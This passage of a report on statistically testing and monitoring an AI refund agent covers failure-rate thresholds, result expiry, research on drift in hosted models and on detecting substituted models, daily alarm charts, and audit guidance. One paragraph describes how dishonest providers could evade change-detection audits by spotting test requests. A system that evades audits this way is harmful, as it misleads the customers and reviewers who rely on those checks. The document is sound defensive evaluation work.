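Dependence between runs also undermines the sequential test. Three failures in a row are strong evidence against an agent if they come from three customers, but if they all come from one customer with a misleading note, the test may reject the agent because of a single unlucky history. Testers should therefore take each run from a new history, in random order.

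Runs that share a machine can also fail together. Gruber and colleagues noticed that infrastructure failures often affected every run on one machine for a short time. They split 200 runs of each test into ten groups of 20, placed the groups on different machines several hours apart, and set aside tests whose results varied between groups but not within them. The shop could likewise spread its runs over a day and check whether failures cluster in time.

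### Many tests at once

Suppose the shop checks 50 tasks after each change and raises an alarm when one gets significantly worse at the 5% level. Even if the change did no harm, the chance of at least one false alarm is 1 − 0.95⁵⁰, or 92%. AgentAssay uses the Holm–Bonferroni method to keep the chance of any false alarm at 5%. It sorts the p-values from smallest to largest and compares the smallest with 0.05/m, where m is the number of tests, the next with 0.05/(m − 1), and so on, stopping at the first one that is too large. Here is an example with five tasks:

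| Task | p-value | Threshold | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cancelled order | 0.004 | 0.010 | Worse |
| Damaged item | 0.011 | 0.0125 | Worse |
| Late delivery | 0.020 | 0.0167 | No alarm |
| Wrong size | 0.040 | 0.025 | No alarm |
| Lost parcel | 0.300 | 0.050 | No alarm |

Without the correction, late delivery and wrong size would also have raised alarms.

A release rule that requires every state to pass has the opposite problem, because a good agent with ten states has ten chances to fail. If it fails 0.2% of the time in every state, it passes all ten 299-run tests with probability 0.55¹⁰, or about 0.3%. Using 773 runs per state and allowing three failures raises the chance to 48% but takes 7,730 runs in total, so the shop should set limits for individual states only where they matter. The rule needs no correction for multiple tests. If one state has a failure rate of 1% or more, it has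 at most a 5% chance of passing its own test, so the agent has at most a 5% chance of passing all ten.

Engineers who compare several versions of a prompt should choose the most promising one, then test it again and count only the new runs. If they write 20 versions, all with a 1% failure rate, and test each with the 299-run plan, the chance that at least one passes is 64%.

Large collections of tests become impractical. t0yv0 calculates that each test in a suite of 1,024 must fail less than once in 10,000 runs for the suite to have a 90% chance of running without a random failure. Confirming that rate for a single test takes about 30,000 runs without a failure. As one alternative, t0yv0 suggests adding up results across many examples, so that a single failure lowers a score instead of blocking a release. That works for the tone of an apology, but a total could hide an overpayment, so the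 refund limit needs its own rule.

### Rules for severe, rare failures

Some failures are so harmful that a limit of 1% is far too high. The number of clean runs needed grows quickly as the limit falls:

| Failure | Highest acceptable rate | Clean runs for 95% confidence |
|---|---|---|
| Confusing explanation | 5% | 59 |
| Payment over $100 without approval | 1% | 299 |
| Refund sent to the wrong customer | 0.1% | 2,995 |
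| Customer records sent to an outsider | 0.01% | 29,956 |

The shop chooses the limits. It might reasonably reject an agent after one leak of customer records, however many clean runs came before. But adopting this rule is not evidence that leaks are rare. An agent that leaks records once in 1,000 runs has a 74% chance of completing 299 runs without a leak.

Testers can sometimes save runs by starting from states where a failure is possible. Suppose the agent can refund the wrong customer only when two customers have the same name, which happens in 1% of requests. If 299 clean runs from such requests show that it picks the wrong person less than 1% of the time, the overall rate is below 1% of 1%, or 0.01%. Showing this with ordinary requests would take 29,956 clean runs. The shorter test assumes that the mistake never happens when the names differ and that only 1% of requests involve a shared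 name. The shop should check that share in its records and make some ordinary runs to look for unexpected causes.

If the shop can't do enough runs, it should change the system so that the agent can't cause the failure. For example, the payment tool could reject any refund to an account other than the one that paid for the order. This check is ordinary software, and engineers can test it exhaustively with little effort. The runs then measure how often the agent attempts such a refund, and a less strict limit on that rate may be enough.

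When a severe failure appears, testers should first check the database and the grader, since the failure may be a recording error. Rechecking the evidence from a run isn't a retry, which would mean running the agent again and accepting the better result. If the failure was real and engineers change the agent, the new version needs its own full set of runs, and the old version's clean runs don't count towards it.

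## Deciding when a result expires and checking another party's result

A passing result describes the refund agent as it was during the test. The model, prompt, notes and customers will all change afterwards, so the shop needs rules for when the result expires. A payment company deciding whether to let the agent send refunds through its system needs those rules too, and a way to check that the original result was sound.

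### What can invalidate a result

A full retest repeats the whole plan. A partial retest covers only the states or tasks that a change can affect, but runs each one as many times as a full retest would.

| Change | How the shop notices | Retest |
|---|---|---|
| New model version | Provider's announcements; version named in replies | Full |
| Unannounced service change | Daily check; tests that detect a changed model | Partial, then full if the partial one fails |
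| Edited prompt | Version control | Full |
| Changed tool | Version control | Partial if only the code changed; full if the model reads different text |
| Grown memory | Monthly count of notes by type | Partial, with memories copied from service |
| Changed data, such as a new returns policy | Hashes of the files; business records | Partial, for the affected states |
| New kind of task | Requests that fit no tested group | New tests for that task |

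An edited prompt needs a full retest because the model reads the prompt before every action. In *Agents of Discovery*, Diefenbacher, Hallin and colleagues (2026) had a GPT-4.1 agent search simulated particle collisions for signs of a new particle, and tried five wordings of the same instructions. Versions telling the agent that the survival of humanity or of a particle collider was at stake led to better analyses than short, businesslike ones. With at most 16 runs per wording, the size of the effect is uncertain, but few engineers would have predicted it. A shop that edits its prompt every week can save money on retests by releasing the edits together once a month.

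After a tool change, the retesting needed depends on whether the model sees anything new. If engineers fix a fault inside the payment tool, it is enough to run cut-point replay and the tasks that use the tool. Rewording the tool's description, however, in effect edits the prompt.

When memory grows, the shop can often just recalculate the average. It needs new runs only if the agent starts writing a kind of note that nobody has tested.

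### Evidence that hosted models drift

Tschisgale and Wulff (2026), in *Daily and Weekly Periodicity in Large Language Model Performance*, tested whether a model performs equally well at all hours. They gave a fixed version of GPT-4o the same multiple-choice physics problem ten times every three hours from August 5 to October 31, 2025, using the same prompt and a temperature of 1. The 6,930 answers scored 0.632 out of 1 on average, with no steady upward or downward trend. Fourier analysis, which separates a series into regular cycles, found six significant cycles with periods between 8.6 hours and 7.3 days. Together they accounted for 20.3% of the variance in the ten-answer averages and moved the score by up to 0.139 from peak to trough.

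Tschisgale and Wulff suggest that providers save computing power at busy times, for example by sending some requests to a compressed version of the model. They didn't test this explanation, and they propose comparing hosted models with ones on private servers.

Chance is another explanation, and the paper's figures make it a strong one. The analysis tested almost 90 frequencies, each at the 5% level, so about four would look significant in a series with no cycles at all. The total variance is also close to what chance alone would produce. Single answers had a standard deviation of 0.260, so with purely random draws, averages of ten answers would have a variance of 0.260² / 10, or 0.0068. The six cycles had a combined power of 0.00139, and if that is 20.3% of the total, the total was about 0.0069. If real cycles had made up a fifth of the variance, the total would have been about 0.0083.

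Two other studies neither confirm nor exclude such cycles. Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (*Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, 2025) monitored the same version of GPT-4o from June to December 2025 and detected no change, but their method compares one 24-hour period with the next, so a daily cycle would cancel out. Diefenbacher and colleagues ran their agent on five days, including a weekend. Responses were faster at the weekend and the quality of the analyses stayed roughly the same, but with so few runs, only a large difference would have been detectable.

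Spreading a test evenly over a full week, as Tschisgale and Wulff recommend, costs nothing extra and protects the result if cycles do exist.

The evidence for change is better over longer periods. In *Probing Materials Knowledge in LLMs*, Venugopal, Mahjoubi and Olivetti (2026) tested four GPT models repeatedly over 18 months, using the same prompts and test set throughout. The models predicted a material's band gap, which determines how well it conducts electricity, from its chemical formula.

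| Model | Average error (electronvolts) | Largest deviation from that average |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 1.3 | 9% |
| GPT-FT, a GPT model with extra training | 0.84 | 13% |
| GPT-3.5 | 2.4 | 19% |
| GPT-4o | 1.9 | 43% |

Venugopal and colleagues attribute the 43% deviation to a change in the service on November 20, 2024. They call the update undocumented but cite an OpenAI publication for it, so a customer who followed OpenAI's announcements might have noticed. GPT-FT, which had extra training, still deviated by 13%. Nobody has identified a cause for the smaller deviations, which could reflect further updates or random variation. The largest deviation in a series tends to grow with the number of measurements, even when the service does not change.

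### Detecting a changed model behind an unchanged name

The cheapest method uses log probabilities, the logarithms of the probabilities that a model assigns to possible next tokens. Chauvin and colleagues sent the letter "x" every hour, asked for one token in reply, and recorded the log probabilities of the most likely tokens. Rounding makes them fluctuate, so the method compares averages from two periods. It then shuffles all the measurements into two random groups many times and counts how often the gap between the groups' averages is at least as large as the gap between the two periods. In laboratory tests, the method could detect a single step of extra training. Hourly monitoring would cost about $0.14 a year at GPT-4.1's prices.

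The team monitored 189 endpoints, each a particular model from a particular provider, and found 37 suspected changes in a combined 42.8 years of observation. None of the providers they contacted confirmed a change. If changes arrive at random at that rate, an endpoint has a 19% chance of changing within three months and a 58% chance within a year. The rate varied between providers, and OpenAI's endpoints had no detected changes in 6.9 years of combined observation, which is compatible with a true rate of up to about 0.4 changes per endpoint per year. The shop could use such figures to set a review date even if it notices no change.

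Many services, including GPT-6 Astra, don't return log probabilities. *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues, 2026) presents B3IT, a method that needs only the text of the reply. B3IT looks for prompts on which two tokens are nearly tied for most likely. These near-ties also make runs hard to reproduce, because repeated requests at temperature zero return sometimes one token and sometimes the other. Even a tiny change to the model usually breaks the tie, and one of the tokens then disappears from the replies.

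The researchers checked 53 endpoints daily for 23 days, using up to five such prompts with three requests each, and found lasting changes in eight. Together AI's public changelog confirmed one of these changes, in which the provider had redirected requests for a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model to a different model with 14 billion parameters. B3IT works best at the lowest temperature, so it is poorly suited to GPT-6 Astra, which doesn't accept a custom temperature.

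A provider can also replace the model for only some requests. *API-TAIL* (2026), from TokenRhythm Technologies, scores each reply by how surprising it would be if the advertised model had written it, and counts the replies that remain surprising after an adjustment for the provider's settings. When a cheaper model answered 10% of 200 requests, the method detected the substitution at least 69% of the time in 13 of 16 test settings, but never detected it in one of the other three. In the main tests, it raised false alarms in at most 6.9% of audits of any honest endpoint. The auditor must run the advertised model to calculate the scores, so the method works only for open-weight models.

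Dishonest providers could evade such tests. *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (2025) warns that a provider could recognise unusual test requests and route them to the genuine model. *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (2025) also considers providers that substitute models at random or behave differently on benchmarks. The shop's test requests are therefore safest when they look like its customers' messages.

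None of these methods measures whether the agent has become worse. A detected change is a reason for a partial retest, and the shop also needs to check the agent's behaviour regularly.

### A daily check of 50 tasks

Suppose the shop runs the agent once a day on each of 50 fixed tasks, restoring the starting state every time. When nothing is wrong, 1% of these runs fail. The shop raises an alarm if three or more fail on the same day. The chance of a false alarm is one minus the chances of zero, one and two failures:

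1 − 0.6050 − 0.3056 − 0.0756 = 1.4%

That is about one false alarm every 72 days. If the failure rate rises to 5%, the same calculation gives

1 − 0.0769 − 0.2025 − 0.2611 = 46%

The check then has a 46% chance of catching the change on any one day and an 84% chance within three days. A rise to 2% triggers an alarm on only 8% of days, so the shop would wait 13 days on average to catch it.

These figures assume independent runs, so engineers should rule out a shared cause, such as a database outage, before attributing failures to the model. Spreading the runs over the day, at about one every half hour, limits how many runs a shared cause can affect and covers busy and quiet periods. Engineers shouldn't tune the prompt on these 50 tasks, because the agent could keep passing them while getting worse at other tasks.

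### Pooling evidence across days

A daily threshold discards useful information. Two failures a day for a week would never trigger the alarm, although the agent should average only one failure every two days. A cumulative chart, also called a CUSUM chart, carries the evidence forward:

new total = max(0, old total + today's failures − 1)

Subtracting one from the total each day keeps it near zero while the failure rate is 1%. At 5%, the agent averages 2.5 failures a day and the total climbs. Suppose the shop raises an alarm when the total reaches 4, and the agent fails 2, 1, 2, 2 and 2 tasks on five successive days. The total goes 1, 1, 2, 3, 4, so the shop raises the alarm on the fifth day, even though no day had three failures.

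| Alarm rule | Average days between false alarms | Average days to notice a rise to 2% | Average days to notice a rise to 5% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 failures in one day | 72 | 13 | 2.2 |
| 4 failures in one day | 627 | 56 | 4.2 |
| Cumulative total of 4 | 677 | 24 | 3.2 |

The last two rules each give a false alarm roughly once in two years, but the cumulative chart detects a rise in the failure rate to 2% in less than half the time the other takes. The three-failure rule is faster still but gives about nine times as many false alarms. The chart's detection times assume that its total is zero when the failure rate rises.

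After an alarm, the shop can send refund requests to human staff while it investigates and retests. Repeating the day's 50 tasks until they pass would bring back the retry problem.

### What an outside reviewer should demand

The payment company's reviewer wasn't present at the test and has to work from what the shop hands over.

| Item | What the reviewer looks for |
|---|---|
| Test specification | An exact claim, with the agent's version and the mix of states |
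| Snapshots | Environment and memory that restore and match their hashes |
| All runs, including discarded ones | A reason for every discarded run that the specification allows |
| Pass rule | Proof that it existed before the first run |
| Grader | Its code or instructions, and its measured error rates |
| Expiry conditions | A review date, and a log of changes since the test |

Discarded runs deserve particular attention. If the shop reports 299 clean runs but started 320, a single overpayment among the other 21 would turn a pass under the zero-failure plan into a fail.

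A date inside a file is weak evidence that the pass rule was written before testing, because anyone can change the date. The shop can instead send the reviewer the specification, or its hash, before testing starts.

### The order of checking

The reviewer should do the cheap checks first, because a serious fault in one of them makes the expensive ones unnecessary.

1. Read the specification and confirm the date of the pass rule.
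2. Count the runs, and compare the total with independent records, such as the model provider's bill and the log of the test payment service.
3. Restore the snapshots and check their hashes.
4. Replay a few trajectories in full. The reviewer should pick them at random and add every failed or discarded run. A mismatch means that the record, the code or the snapshot is not the one the shop used.
5. Grade the saved final states again, including some with violations that the reviewer has planted.
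6. Recalculate the verdict from the corrected results.
7. Run fresh trials with a live model.

A reviewer who replays ten randomly chosen trajectories has a 65% chance of finding at least one faulty record if 10% of the records are faulty, and a 40% chance if 5% are. To have a 95% chance of finding one when 5% are faulty, the reviewer needs to replay about 59.

Fresh trials are the only step that tests the agent rather than the paperwork. The reviewer should use new customer messages and memory histories, since the shop may have tuned its agent on the old ones. A few trials can expose a badly wrong claim but can't confirm a strict one. For example, 59 clean runs rule out a failure rate of 5%, but not 1%. Three failures in 59 runs would be strong evidence against the shop's claim, because an agent that fails 1% of the time would have three or more failures in only about 2% of such tests. Confirming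 the 1% limit independently takes the full 299 clean runs.

### Closed and withdrawn models

When the provider keeps a model's weights private, the reviewer can open an account and run the shop's specification on the hosted service. If the results differ from the shop's, either the original claim was wrong or the service has changed since. A daily record that starts on the date of the test helps distinguish these explanations. If 50 daily tasks and a change detector show nothing unusual for two months, a change in the service becomes a less convincing explanation.

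A provider could in principle prove which model produced an output, but the cryptographic method Chauvin and colleagues describe takes several minutes per proof for a model with 13 billion parameters. A faster method based on compact fingerprints of the computation still needs the provider's cooperation.

If the provider has withdrawn the model, the reviewer can't run new trials. The reviewer can still complete the first six steps, which may show that the shop reported its test honestly and calculated the verdict correctly. But the shop can no longer run that agent either, so the result provides no evidence about the agent now serving customers. A shop that expects to defend its results for years has a good reason to choose an open-weight model, because it can store the weights and give the reviewer an exact copy.

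### Official guidance in late 2026

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) has published several relevant documents, which guide people who run evaluations but do not certify agents. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* introduced AI 800-2, a draft on automated benchmark tests of language models, and invited comments until March 31, 2026. The draft's practices are voluntary, according to *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026), in which researchers at Princeton University urged NIST to consider findings on the reliability of agents.

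In a companion report, *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models*, Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues (2026) recommend statistical models that estimate the difficulty of each question and divide the variance of the scores into its sources. They demonstrate the approach on 22 language models and three benchmarks. The shop could use the approach to separate variation between memory histories from variation between runs.

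A draft from August 2026 addresses agents more directly. ANSI's *NIST Seeks Comments on New AI Evaluation Framework* (2026) describes the draft's four-stage method for organisations to design their own assessments, and lists agentic systems among the kinds of AI it can cover. *NIST Launches AI Evaluation Program With Secure Testbed for Model Assessment* (Bordoloi, 2026) reports that NIST has also started testing models on data their developers haven't seen, beginning with models that analyse images.

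International guidance has a similar gap. A best-practice document from NAAIMES (2026), a network of government AI institutes, excludes agent tests because they raise extra questions about reliability, scaffolds and isolated test environments. It refers readers to other work, including AI 800-2 and the reliability study by Rabanser and colleagues. Companies can be certified under ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard from 2023, but the certificate covers how a company manages its AI systems, not how often a particular agent fails.

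The White House accord of September 2026 introduces audits at the companies that build the most advanced models. It is voluntary and also covers internal controls and oversight by company boards, according to *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026). *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026) reports that the six signatories are due to hire external auditors by December 31, with control standards and board reviews due in January.

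Auditors have criticised the arrangement. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, asks who will audit the auditors, and Federal News Network's *I audit tech companies for a living* (2026) argues that the accord needs rules for auditors. Both writers' firms sell audits and could gain from such rules, but the concern is reasonable because a company that chooses and pays its own auditor may prefer a lenient one.

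Neither the accord nor the NIST and NAAIMES documents provide a recognised certificate that a particular agent behaves as its operator claims. An audit of OpenAI's safety controls would not show whether the shop's refund agent asks before paying $120. If a seller calls an agent "certified", the buyer should ask who tested which version, against what specification, and when the result expires.
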